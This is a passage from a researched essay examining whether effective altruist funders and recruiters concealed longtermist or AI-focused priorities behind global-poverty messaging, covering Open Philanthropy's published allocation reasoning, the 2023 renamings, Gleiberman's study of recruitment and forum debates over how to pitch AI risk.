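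Arepo's condition also doesn't hold for every advocate. Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety, wrote in the thread that she is not a longtermist, and that anything that killed most people would also kill most of whatever group a person cares about. Somebody who thinks this way has almost as much reason to prevent the 99% disaster as the total one, and means "it might kill you" just as the listener understands it. By contrast, the fundraiser with the two viruses may say "extinction" and believe every word, but his donor may assume that he is working on whatever is most likely to kill her.

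## What funders have written about their reasons

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has published several plans that can show which dangers its money is meant to fight. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive who left in April 2024, wrote the most revealing ones to explain how the organisation chose its causes, though he also hoped to interest other donors.

### The case for AI in 2016

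In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. He judged causes by their importance, how few people were working on them, and whether more money would help. He gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He thought terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or that it might cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. He saw few researchers trying to prevent this, and he had come to think they could do useful technical work.

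His reasoning doesn't depend on trillions of future people. By that reasoning, an AI accident that killed a billion people in 2034 would be a catastrophe whether or not anybody was born afterwards. The main text's closest reference to the far future is its statement that misuse could have "long-lasting or even permanent effects on the world as a whole".

A critic can reply that the far future may still have influenced him. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but that the stakes were large enough to make up for that. The less likely a disaster is, the more the case for preventing it depends on how many lives one counts, and he did not say how many he counted. But he worried that publicity about the risks would lead to inaccurate media coverage and premature regulation, so he was hardly trying to frighten the public into supporting him.

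That December, Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why the organisation did not put all its money behind one cause. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview favours malaria nets, another getting hens out of cages, and another reducing global catastrophic risks. A footnote describes someone who might hold the last of these. This person accepts total utilitarianism and the argument of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, about the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and concludes that catastrophic risks are far more important than other causes.

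Karnofsky's main argument for spreading the money is that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as AI or farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the same sum does five times as much good when spent on the best one as on any other. Giving each a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good through the best one and 1 through each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Giving the whole budget to the best one does only 10, twice the 5 from a tenth of it.

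The result reverses if the best worldview is far better than the others. If it were a thousand times as good, backing it alone would do 2,000 units of good, and spreading the money would do 1,009. Karnofsky accepted this, saying that the argument works only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value and that he considered the plausible ones "in the same ballpark". Someone who took 100 trillion future lives at face value would probably disagree, because preventing extinction would then do much more than five times as much good as most other causes. In 2016, then, Karnofsky knew the far-future arithmetic but did not set the budget by it alone.

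He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with the most money should spend some of it on each person's favourite cause. Under that agreement, a rich longtermist would owe something to the person who cares about malaria, even if the longtermist calculated that spending on the far future would do more good.

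### Dividing the money in 2018

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update, also by Karnofsky, on how it expected to divide its capital. It would put the money into separate "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. At least 50% of all available capital would probably go to "long-termist" buckets. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the near future meant charities that GiveWell recommended. Karnofsky also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy causes and scientific research. Much of the rest was undecided.

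The organisation would judge grants in the long-termist buckets by how much they improved the odds of good long-term outcomes for civilisation. This rule helps the critics' case more than anything else the funders have written. Under it, the fundraiser in the two-virus example could properly work on the virus that would kill everyone, even though the other was far more likely to reach his donor's family.

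The 50% was a forecast, and Karnofsky warned that it could easily change. Good Ventures would make the final decision. The forecast also mostly covered money the couple had not yet given, since their giving might not peak for ten years or more. It is therefore compatible with the Forbes India report that the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health.

Karnofsky wrote that he had moved towards longtermism partly because the people who seemed to him most knowledgeable and reflective about effective altruism disproportionately favoured it. His intuition was that helping people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it more likely that extra happy people exist, but he had found good arguments on the other side. He thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would come to believe preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than a count of "lives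 saved today" would imply.

An ordinary expected-value calculation would treat a 10% chance of a trillion as 100 billion, which is more than anything done for living people could match. Karnofsky saw that this method would commit practically the whole portfolio to the long-termist view, and he proposed the buckets partly to avoid that. He was suspicious of radical conclusions that rest on speculation about the distant future, and thought it begged the question to answer that suspicion with a calculation that the speculative number was bound to dominate.

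His "near-termist" view was also not strictly limited to people now alive. One version counted the good that a grant could observably do within about 50 years. Another included benefits to future generations, up to a limit of perhaps 10 to 100 times the number of people now alive. The upper limit is about 800 billion people, far fewer than 100 trillion.

Karnofsky wrote in a parenthesis that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be justified "by its benefits for the current generation alone". He did not show that any particular grant met this standard, and grants in a long-termist bucket did not have to. But he wrote this about three years before Torres's 2021 essays, so advocates did not invent the present-people case to escape the criticism in them.

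His reasons for the charity bucket are more awkward for him because they include how outsiders would see the organisation. In 2016 he wrote that working on some causes whose value is easy to see would help "casual observers (such as the press)" understand its motives. In 2018 he went further and saw some appeal in explaining the bucket as "clear, costly, credible signaling of the right values". He thought that if he knew less about subjects like AI risk, he would instinctively distrust a funder that gave nothing to straightforward charity.

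To a critic like Weiss-Blatt, this will sound as though the malaria money is meant to make the AI money respectable. By his own account, that was part of his reasoning, but he also said he would not feel he was living up to his own morality if he gave nothing to proven ways of helping the poor. The other board members mostly did not share the signalling argument, though he thought that without such giving they would worry more about deceiving themselves. The signal would also be accurate in that the money does pay for malaria nets, and it would mislead only someone who took the nets to be typical of the whole portfolio.

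### Karnofsky's own position

In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, a later essay on his personal blog, Karnofsky writes a debate between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. Before it begins, he says he is himself convinced that the risks from AI deserve attention mostly because they are "really, really big and really, really neglected". He thinks they would be worth focusing on even with "much more modest estimates" of how many people might be affected.

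This is the clearest statement by anyone who ran a major funder that his view did not depend on the far future. It is slightly weaker than it first looks, because "more modest" need not mean counting only the living. The essay opens with several possible totals, including the 8 billion people now alive, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, and the 625 quadrillion who might ever be born. The second number is modest compared with the third, but someone who used it would still be counting mostly unborn people. The unborn would make up ten-elevenths of a combined 88 billion, or nine-tenths of the 80 billion if that figure already includes the living.

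He would be "less sold" on working on these risks if they were very small, and a case from the dialogue shows why. The utilitarian Holden compares a life's work that prevents 10,000 untimely deaths with one that lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million. If the expected number of future people is 10<sup>16</sup>, the reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives, far more than the 10,000. It is worth only 80 lives if we count just the people alive now, as in Greaves and MacAskill's example.

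For the benefit to people alive today to justify the choice on its own, the person would have to lower the risk by more than about one chance in 800,000. That is more plausible when the risk is large and hardly anyone is working on it, as Karnofsky believes is true of AI. His position therefore depends on his estimate of the danger, and a reader who thought the danger tiny could reach his conclusion only by also counting people in the far future.

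At the end he imagines deciding how to spend $1 billion. He would spend "a chunk of it" on existential risk based on the arguments about future people alone, but probably not the majority. He is more persuaded by a different case for working on AI, one that needs no unusual views about population ethics. In 2018 he had expected at least half of the funder's capital to go to long-termist buckets. Either he had become less convinced by the far-future arguments since then, or other reasons had also supported that allocation all along. The essay doesn't show which, and it covers only his own beliefs, so his colleagues may have had different reasons.

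### The renamings of 2023

In November 2023, Barnes complained about the switch from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks" (GCRs) and listed examples, three of which involve a name change.

| Organisation | Earlier name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, for a team | EA Community Growth (Longtermism) | GCR Capacity Building |
| Longview Philanthropy, for a fund | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
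| Giving What We Can, for a cause area | Creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks |

Longview advises large donors, and Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Barnes guessed that the name changes were almost entirely due to concern about public relations, but he said he was pretty uncertain and offered no internal documents or statements from the people who chose the names. The speed of the change struck him. The movement had promoted longtermism hard when MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, and a year later it seemed to be disowning the word with hardly any explanation. He thought it was probably wrong to persuade people with one reason while privately wanting them to act on another.

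Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied that its new name "really was not based on PR". Some donors want to reduce catastrophic risks for the sake of future generations, and others think this is the best way to help people alive today. Giving What We Can wanted a name that covered both groups. Townsend added that Giving What We Can would still recommend projects that made sense only to a longtermist. He finds longtermism very compelling himself and was personally disappointed to see the movement talk about it less.

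The old name, "Creating a better future", makes his account easier to believe, because it mentions neither longtermism nor catastrophe and could equally describe a charity that builds schools. Someone who wanted to hide a longtermist programme from donors would have had little reason to replace it. The organisation's later conduct also fits his account. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can considered relying on a fund for nuclear weapons policy, the only one of eight candidates that was available and ready for evaluation. Even if that fund passed evaluation, the organisation did not expect to give it all the money, because it wanted to serve donors with a range of worldviews.

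Townsend's answer about the Longtermism Fund explains only why Giving What We Can stepped back from it. Giving What We Can had helped create the fund and handled its communications, and he said it gave up that role so it could judge Longview's grants independently. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* gives the same explanation. That same month, Townsend (2023) recommended the fund in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* and planned to give it half the budget of Giving What We Can's own fund for catastrophic risks. None of these sources explains why Longview changed the fund's name, and nobody replied to Barnes on Longview's behalf.

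The fund's descriptions changed more slowly than its name. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a page that already used the new name, still began by saying that the fund "works to safeguard the long-term future". A later version from Giving What We Can opened with "global security risks from emerging technologies". Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, written when the fund closed in 2026, said it had been launched in August 2022 to support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies", although it was then called the Longtermism Fund. By the time it closed, the fund had received contributions from more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million. One would expect this gradual loss of the older language whether Longview thought it put people off or had simply found a more exact description of its grants.

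Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the change "isn't mostly a PR thing for me". She had defended it in a 2023 essay, and said she had shared a draft in summer 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent donor to effective altruism, collapsed that November, so she cannot have been reacting to that scandal. But Torres had attacked longtermism in print in 2021, and the early draft does not rule out concern about that criticism.

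Her other reasons are more informative. She thought that people who did outreach often wanted to interest others in AI or catastrophic risk, and talked about longtermism mainly out of habit. She had also come to expect powerful AI sooner, so the nearer danger seemed the natural subject. She still considered "longtermism" a useful name for the view. She wrote "mostly", so concern about image may have played some part, and she was giving her own reasons, not an official account of why the team changed its name.

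David Moss, whose organisation Rethink Priorities has tested messages for effective altruist groups, doubted that anyone knew whether the new terms were better for public relations. He knew of no study that had compared the terms directly, and his past tests had often produced surprising results. An organisation could still act on a hunch about what the public likes, but if nobody knew which name would be more popular, choosing the new one is weak evidence of a public relations motive.

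One effective altruist argued on the forum that people need not be longtermists to support work on global catastrophic risks, since plenty of other views favour it. The same person added that longtermism clearly does matter to how Open Philanthropy ranks preventing an existential catastrophe against preventing a disaster from which humanity would recover. This distinction explains why both sides can sound right. "Global catastrophic risk" is a fair name for a field that people join for different reasons. But the word "longtermism", despite its faults, gave donors a better hint of how a longtermist grantmaker would choose between two projects in that field.

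### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund kept the older language until it closed. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) describes the fund's remit as "broadly longtermist", though in recent years the fund had worked mostly on AI risk. It began in 2017 and made more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million. Oliver Habryka, who wrote about the movement's "implicit promises" to the outside world, was one of its managers.

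A donor who chose the fund for its name might have expected to support institutions that would last for centuries, but would mostly have paid for AI safety. Someone afraid of dying in an AI disaster in 2035 might have passed it over because the name suggested work on the distant future. The old name supports Zabel's complaint that longtermist terms described the work poorly, though it was not deceptive.

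The outgoing managers said they were closing the fund because other funders had entered the field, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the fund's more unusual grants created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed it. Some of those grants also risked harming the movement's reputation, but the managers did not cite the reputation of longtermism. They retired the name because they thought a new team should build its own track record.

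EA Funds says the main purpose of the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is to reduce global catastrophic risks through work on AI safety and governance. The fund will also consider grants on "flourishing futures" and the sentience of digital minds, though it expects these to be a small minority. Someone who cared only about surviving would have little reason to fund either. The launch announcement mentions both, so prospective donors can at least see that survival is not the fund's only aim.

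### The current reasons, and who reads them

Coefficient Giving explained its current reasons for funding AI safety when it adopted that name in November 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that AI could pose "unprecedented risks" and that there is limited time to put technical and policy safeguards in place. He also argued that competing companies spend too little on safety, because a company that makes its AI more capable collects the reward quickly, while the risks are uncertain and fall largely on other people. Philanthropists, he wrote, can make up some of the difference.

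Berger did not appeal to future generations, and his argument does not depend on them, because a company that endangers its neighbours to get ahead of a rival is a problem for those neighbours regardless of the far future.

The published sums don't show how much influence longtermism now has. Coefficient Giving directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement, but Berger gave no separate total for AI. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million in 2026 for the near-term opportunities GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving later raised this to $1 billion, according to EA Funds, and described the increase as a one-off. That is a great deal to spend on people alive now if the purpose is only to look respectable, but it doesn't show what share of funding goes to AI or what standard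 the organisation uses to choose those grants.

In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's first director of communications wrote that the organization would continue to "allocate resources across multiple worldviews". The announcement does not list the worldviews or give the share of resources each receives. Neither of the 2025 statements shows whether the 2018 forecast came true.

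Open Philanthropy put the 50% forecast, the standard for judging grants and the remark about a trillion on its public website, so critics who call its far-future reasons private are wrong about the 2018 update. Karnofsky even published the thought that charity for the poor might make people trust him. An organisation trying to conceal its motives would have left most of this out.

A general audience may not have come across this reasoning. The older posts are long, and Karnofsky wrote them for people willing to read about population ethics and the moral weight of chickens. Open Philanthropy's former page about its AI programme was much easier to follow. On it, the organisation warned that AI might cause harm through misuse, accidents or effects on society, possibly on the scale of a global catastrophe. A visitor who read only that introduction would have learned of a danger to people like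 herself, but not about the standard for long-termist grants.

The director of communications recalled that job candidates, journalists and grantees often found it hard to tell what the organisation did or why it mattered. "The substance was there, just buried," the director wrote. The comment was about the whole website, not longtermism in particular. But journalists and grantees have more reason than most people to look, so a mother who had read a leaflet from a campaign the funder supported would be much less likely to find a 2018 post about buckets of capital.

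On its new site, Coefficient Giving says it measures a cause's importance partly by "how many individuals are affected". For extinction risk, that could mean the 8 billion people who would die or the 100 trillion who might otherwise have lived. Most visitors will probably assume it means the 8 billion.

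## How newcomers have been recruited

When Weiss-Blatt accused effective altruists of planning to lead their donors from malaria nets to AI, she relied largely on research by Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that from the beginning the movement's leaders offered the public a version about global poverty, while among themselves they cared most about AI and existential risk. She supports this with many records from the time.

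### Gleiberman's study

Gleiberman read effective altruists' online discussions for four years without joining in. She gathered more than 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from three discussion sites: the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong, and Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians that closed in 2014. The rest included blogs, talks, course syllabuses, tax forms and grant databases. She also traced where funders' money went, and used web archives to recover deleted pages and see how organisations had changed their wording.

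She interviewed nobody. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's forum and main conferences, advises members to consult it before giving interviews, so she expected people to speak less freely to her than to each other. She was probably right, but without interviews she couldn't ask anyone what they had meant by a remark from ten years earlier.

Her central claim is that a few agreeable phrases mean one thing in "public-facing" effective altruism and another in what she calls the "core".

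| Phrase | Public-facing meaning | Core meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials of aid programmes | Estimates of expected value |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, preventable disease, factory farming | Unsafe AI and biotechnology, technological stagnation |
| Helping others | Giving to charities that serve the poor | Supporting people who work to protect the future |

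Most of the table contrasts poverty with AI, and only "impartiality" bears directly on present and future lives. A student may agree that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child next door, and then hear that a child born in the year 3000 matters as much as either. If a recruiter tells her she has already accepted the claim about the future child, he is cheating, because she agreed only about places. If he says the same reasoning may apply to time and asks what she thinks, he is making an argument she can reject. Gleiberman's examples show that effective altruists used "impartiality" in both ways, but not how often they cheated.

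### The funnel

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, an idea it borrowed from marketing. The "audience", at the wide top, is members of the public who find the ideas interesting. "Followers" understand the basic principles. "Participants" use the movement's research to choose charities, and many have pledged 10% of their income. "Contributors" also help the movement grow, for instance by running a local group. People in the "core" devote their careers or other resources to the movement's ideas, and the "leadership" runs its main organisations or leads its thinking. The Centre called it "leakage" when somebody lost interest and left.

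Many organisations recruit like this without objection. A choir, for example, may hold a free singing afternoon to attract members. Gleiberman's complaint is that effective altruists change the activity as newcomers become more involved. At first, doing good means giving to the charities that GiveWell recommends. Later it means building the movement, becoming vegan, or worrying about pandemics and climate change. Finally it means working full-time on AI safety or on recruiting other people. Because the same phrases recur at every stage, each step feels like a small extension of the last. She calls the result a "credibility bridge".

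The movement's focus has shifted between attracting newcomers and deepening the involvement of people it had already reached. Between about 2013 and 2016 it concentrated on newcomers, through MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, his column in the online magazine Quartz and a TED talk by Singer, all of which relied on examples of poverty. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the Centre, argued that mass media garbled the ideas as they were passed on, and that it was better to explain them fully to fewer people, preferably in person. By 2018 the Centre was concentrating on turning contributors into core members. In 2021 Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warned that without more newcomers the movement would run out of moderately engaged people to involve more deeply.

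Vaughan's policy should have made a switch less likely, since people who hear the whole story at the start have less to discover later. Gleiberman sees the policy as a way of selecting people already inclined to accept the core ideas. It could easily have had both effects.

### What recruiters wrote at the time

Her most damaging evidence is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia. A high-school student remarked that 80,000 Hours, then called High Impact Careers, always talked about "lives saved" and never mentioned anything else to donate to. A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly right. Utilitymonster said the organisation should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity arose.

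This is a plan to tell the public one thing and committed members another, from someone who was apparently in a position to act on it. Utilitymonster also estimated that 10–15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were interested in existential risk. Gleiberman withholds the person's name, but notes that well-known effective altruists on the forum never disputed the person's claim to be a leader. The plan is still one person's opinion about what 80,000 Hours should do, not a decision by the people who ran the organization.

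MacAskill's remark from 2012 is milder. He wrote on the same forum that newcomers usually care first about the poor or about animals, and that once they hear the case for reducing existential risk they "often are convinced" by it. Gleiberman says MacAskill wrote this approvingly. But he was describing people who change their minds after hearing an argument, and he could be pleased about that without having tricked any of them. The remark proves that he knew about the pattern in the year the movement formally began, and apparently liked it, but not that he had designed it.

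Jonas Vollmer, who had helped to found or lead Raising for Effective Giving, was more candid in 2018. He wrote in a public Facebook group that the organisation "prioritizes long-term future causes, it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". If the organisation passed the money on, a donor who gave to a poverty charity still helped the poor, but she would have been wrong about what the fundraisers thought most important.

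Two of the best-known writers on AI risk advised keeping AI out of public view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the movement's other causes mattered only because they eventually brought more people to "the actual plot", and in 2015 that putting AI in its public image was "just shooting yourself in the foot". Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed in 2015 that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2022 he recommended that advocates tell people AI might kill them. A critic can say that he wanted whichever message worked, but the change also fits another explanation, that he may have come to think the danger was closer and the public readier to hear about it.

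### Hidden in plain sight

Gleiberman herself says the interest in AI and existential risk was "hidden in plain sight". Her references include a 2012 page on the 80,000 Hours website about the Future of Humanity Institute, an interview on the site from the same year about existential risk research, and a 2013 post called "How Important are Future Generations?" A student who explored the site could have found both the cause and the far-future reason for it about two years after Utilitymonster recommended saving existential risk for committed members. From 2016, 80,000 Hours consistently put AI and existential risk at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems.

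The information was available to anyone who already suspected it was there, but a student who had read only MacAskill's column would have had no reason to look for it. Gleiberman argues persuasively that most journalists and academics didn't suspect it either. Singer's 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do* illustrates how little the public heard. Its last chapter discusses Bostrom's argument about extinction, but presents it as one of "the further reaches of conversations" among philosophers. "If these discussions lead in strange directions, never mind," Singer tells the reader.

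Her dates also contradict the common story that the movement turned to AI late, after years of work on malaria. Ord was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he thought of Giving What We Can. Beckstead was already writing about existential risk in 2010, when he helped start its first American chapter. Newspapers at the time accurately described him as a graduate student who gave generously to the poor, but they did not mention his research.

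MacAskill encouraged the story in 2022 when he wrote that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold" and that he had taken a long time to accept longtermism. Gleiberman finds this hard to reconcile with MacAskill's posts from 2010 to 2012, which list existential risk among the causes his organisations might support. The two are compatible, because someone can list a cause, and even be glad when others choose it, years before he ranks it first himself. But readers of his recollection could easily conclude, wrongly, that his colleagues had come to the subject as slowly as he had.

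Gleiberman's choice of texts is another weakness of the study. She gave priority to posts by leaders and core members and to discussions of how to present the movement. This was a sensible way to find out whether anyone discussed a two-level message, but it doesn't reliably show how common the idea was. She also does not report how many of the 4,836 texts support her account and how many count against it.

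Her argument also depends partly on how she defines the "core". She treats the movement as whatever its founders, funders and most engaged members want it to be. On this definition, people who call themselves effective altruists because they want to reduce poverty are "grassroots" supporters and stand partly outside the group. She concedes that some deeply involved members still put poverty first. She also describes the movement's support for GiveWell's charities as "token", although Moskovitz and Tuna have given more to global health than to anything else.

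She accuses effective altruists of misleading people about what kind of good they meant to do. But she writes that she has "no doubt" that everyone in the movement believes they are doing good, and that those who embrace longtermism do so out of real conviction.

For the dispute about AI, the most important limit is that she compares poverty with AI, not present lives with future ones. Even if every recruiter had worked on AI only because he feared it would kill his own children, he could still have drawn people in by talking about malaria nets, and her documents would look much the same. They are good evidence that some recruiters hid a cause behind a more popular one.

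She does use the term "motte-and-bailey", but for a different retreat, in which effective altruists criticized for longtermism fall back on saying they only want to do good. Freddie deBoer makes the same complaint in *The Effective Altruism Scam 2.0*. He thinks the official definition of effective altruism is too banal for anyone to object to, while the specific projects behind it are odd, and he calls this a "shell game". "We only want to do good" is much easier to defend than "AI could kill everyone alive", which plenty of people dispute.

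### How members responded

Several members had raised the same worry years before the paper came out. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, wrote that the public material was mostly about poverty, but that at a conference in Oxford he found most of the central people thought the far future was more promising. He agreed with them but was still uneasy, and wrote that with some exaggeration the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church", in which people learn very different ideas as they go deeper. An anonymous former employee of an effective altruist organisation reported in 2017 that colleagues had described poverty, with a wink, as a way to get people in the door.

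Other members didn't mind. One, who signed himself Jeremy, came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept the case for working on existential risk, but "never felt duped". He valued the movement's "cause neutrality", its willingness to choose causes by how much good they do, and thought this led naturally to less conventional causes. His experience contradicts the claim that the movement tricked everyone who changed causes. It doesn't show how many people felt tricked, because those who did were more likely to leave, and people who have left seldom post on the movement's forum.

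The blogger Ozy Brennan proposed in 2017 that effective altruists name the cause they think best. Brennan complained that much introductory material used examples about poverty even when the writer gave only to Yudkowsky's institute. Others thought this asked too much, since a poverty example can illustrate a principle without being the writer's own priority. But that defence fails if readers give money because they think the examples are the point, as many early supporters did.

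By 2019 the movement was advising local groups to avoid a "bait and switch". It still suggested starting with better-known causes such as poverty and animal welfare, but warned that mentioning only those could mislead people who then arrived at a meeting about something far more speculative. Groups that follow this advice tell newcomers early on that many members work on AI. That answers most of Weiss-Blatt's complaint, although the advice came several years too late for people who joined between 2013 and 2016.

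### Recruiting now

Some effective altruists still recommend promoting charitable giving as a way to bring people into the movement. *Why your EA group should promote effective giving and how* calls giving "great scaffolding to bring people further into EA" and describes promoting it as "extremely tactically wise". It cites a survey in which 35% of respondents said GiveWell had been important in getting them involved, and 21% said the same of Giving What We Can. Townsend of Giving What We Can wrote that he personally saw bringing more people into effective altruism as one of the main ways it could have an impact. Neither says that the newcomers should end up working on AI. Both discuss the tactic on a public forum, though someone who has just pledged a tenth of their salary to fight malaria may not know that their giving is also seen as a way to draw them further into effective altruism.

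The introductory course is more open about the range of causes. The syllabus of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* begins by telling students that the course will teach principles and tools and share arguments for working on particular problems, such as global health or biosecurity. It adds that people in the movement tend to favour splitting resources between problems but disagree about the split. This warns students that their teachers may favour different causes, but gives them less warning that people can support the same cause for different reasons, such as working on biosecurity to protect people alive now or people in the far future.

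*Effective altruism in depth*, on the movement's main website, uses pandemics as an example of a big and neglected problem. It warns that nothing rules out a disease more infectious than the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and as deadly as smallpox. That possibility is a reason to worry even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The essay's example of useful work is a research centre that also helped living people by contributing to the response to COVID-19.

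In the early 2020s, some introductory material did nearly the opposite of what critics of AI safety allege. According to Gleiberman, it opened with future generations and the equal worth of all people, gave climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as examples, and added AI almost as an afterthought. The writers were open about their concern for the far future but reticent about AI. Open Philanthropy also paid for university teaching on these subjects, including a philosophy course at Seton Hall University with "Longtermism" in its title. Another project offered students prizes of up to $15,000 for essays on *The Precipice*, in which Ord gives both the present-people case and the far-future case. Longtermists did not hide the far future from people who took that course or read that book.

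Recruiters have since also become more direct about AI. In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its top recommended careers already centred on AI, biosecurity, forecasting and building the movement by 2022, so the change was smaller than it sounds. But a student who comes to an organisation for advice about AGI has little reason to complain that it switched her from malaria to AI.

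Courses on AI safety can also recruit people who have never heard of effective altruism, and these courses may have close ties to the movement. Gleiberman lists two providers, AGI Safety Fundamentals and BlueDot Impact, among organisations that belong to effective altruism or work alongside it. A student who learns of these ties only later might feel misled about who was teaching her, even if everything she learned about AI was true.

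The European Summer Program on Rationality is a harder case. It offers mathematically gifted teenagers an all-expenses-paid summer camp. Kulveit, who had been uneasy about the gap between the movement's public and private priorities, was leading it by 2023. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $5 million since it became independent, from a budget for longtermist work. Gleiberman describes the camp as an entry point to a career in AI safety. A teenager who goes for the mathematics may enjoy the summer and learn a great deal. But if Gleiberman is right, Open Philanthropy is paying partly to draw students into AI safety, which the camp's name doesn't mention.

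Naming AI at the start therefore removes one complaint, but newcomers could still object to the reason given for working on it. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of people who coordinate the movement, proposes that effective altruists take on the whole transition to a society with AGI. It lists the concentration of power, AI persuasion, the character of AI systems and the welfare of AI systems among the neglected areas they should work on. People now alive have an obvious interest in who holds power, but a much weaker one in whether AI systems are happy.

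Suppose a programmer takes a course on AI safety because she is afraid of dying at 45. If the course leads to a job that makes AI less likely to escape human control, she has got what she came for, whatever her recruiter believes about the far future. If he always meant to steer her towards the welfare of digital minds and used her fear to enrol her, she is in much the same position as a donor who came for malaria nets. The movement's 2019 advice would help here too, since he could mention digital minds on the first day.

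## The forum debate over which reason to lead with

From 2022 onwards, effective altruists argued on their forum about whether to tell newcomers first that AI might kill them or that future generations matter. Critics can find passages that compare the two reasons by how well they would persuade people. But several of those who wanted to lead with the danger were giving their own reason for working on it, and both sides argued in public.

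### The case for leading with the danger

Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, argued in early 2022 that introductory courses should concentrate on the chance that AI or an engineered disease would cause human extinction within the students' lifetimes. He thought the chance was high enough to justify a career spent reducing it. He summarised the pitch as "holy shit, x-risk", meaning existential risk. He is sceptical of total utilitarianism, cares more about people alive now than about distant generations, and doesn't really identify as a longtermist.

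Nanda argued that a stranger will accept only so many odd ideas. Two of them are that AI might kill everyone and that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. A student who rejects the second may leave before anyone mentions AI. Students who believe AI is dangerous will usually want to reduce the danger even if they reject the moral claim, but accepting the moral claim alone gives them no reason to work on AI. Nanda therefore called moral philosophy in introductory material an "unnecessary distraction".

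Nanda conceded that longtermism could matter much more to somebody who thought the danger from AI was tiny. One reader pointed out that Nanda needed over a page to argue that AI is dangerous, while the case for longtermism fits into a few sentences. By the end of their exchange, Nanda was willing to keep some longtermism in the courses if it came after the argument about AI's dangers and students heard that they could work on AI without accepting it.

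Other readers complained that the pitch left out effective altruists who work on poverty or animals. By 2026, one member who doesn't work on AI was asking why such people should take part in the movement if it had decided that AI safety was the answer.

Alexander made nearly the same argument in April 2022 in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, and apologised to Nanda for "accidentally plagiarizing him". He told readers under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they knew, in a version he called deliberately inflammatory. He thought this was better than talking about longtermism because listeners would not have to accept a controversial philosophy, critics would find it harder to accuse advocates of neglecting people who are suffering now, and any argument would be about whether the danger is real. Deflecting criticism mainly benefits the speaker, but arguing about whether the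 danger is real also helps the listener, who can then dispute the claim that matters most to her.

Alexander made an exception for philosophers, who he thought shouldn't worry about public relations and "should say so" if longtermism motivated them. He didn't explain why this duty should stop at philosophers. A recruiter who became a longtermist by reading philosophers has the same motive, but Alexander's advice seems to let the recruiter leave it out when talking to the public.

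His readers had conflicting experiences. One said that university students and organisers often had serious doubts about longtermism as a philosophy but not about trying to prevent billions of deaths this century. Another talked regularly with new effective altruists and found them more willing to take longtermism seriously than the idea that AI would kill them personally. This reader thought the "most honest" approach was to be open about both the moral view and the estimate of the danger.

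A different reader defended the longtermist argument because listeners have to take less on trust. On a longtermist view, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years makes AI risk an extremely important problem. A warning that "you might die" is urgent only if the chance is much higher, and this reader's own estimate rested on a "feeling you get after working on this over years". Someone in that position can't easily show a stranger why the danger is high, and may find it more honest to use an argument that works even if the danger is low.

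In July 2022 a pseudonymous author reversed the critics' accusation. *My most likely reason to die young is AI x risk* compares a young person's chance of dying because of AI with their chance of dying from other causes. The author wanted to show that AI safety is a pressing problem for people alive today, and thought that talk of longtermism obscured this in a way that was "misleading and harmful". On this view, an introduction that begins with the year 30,000 obscures the real reason to worry.

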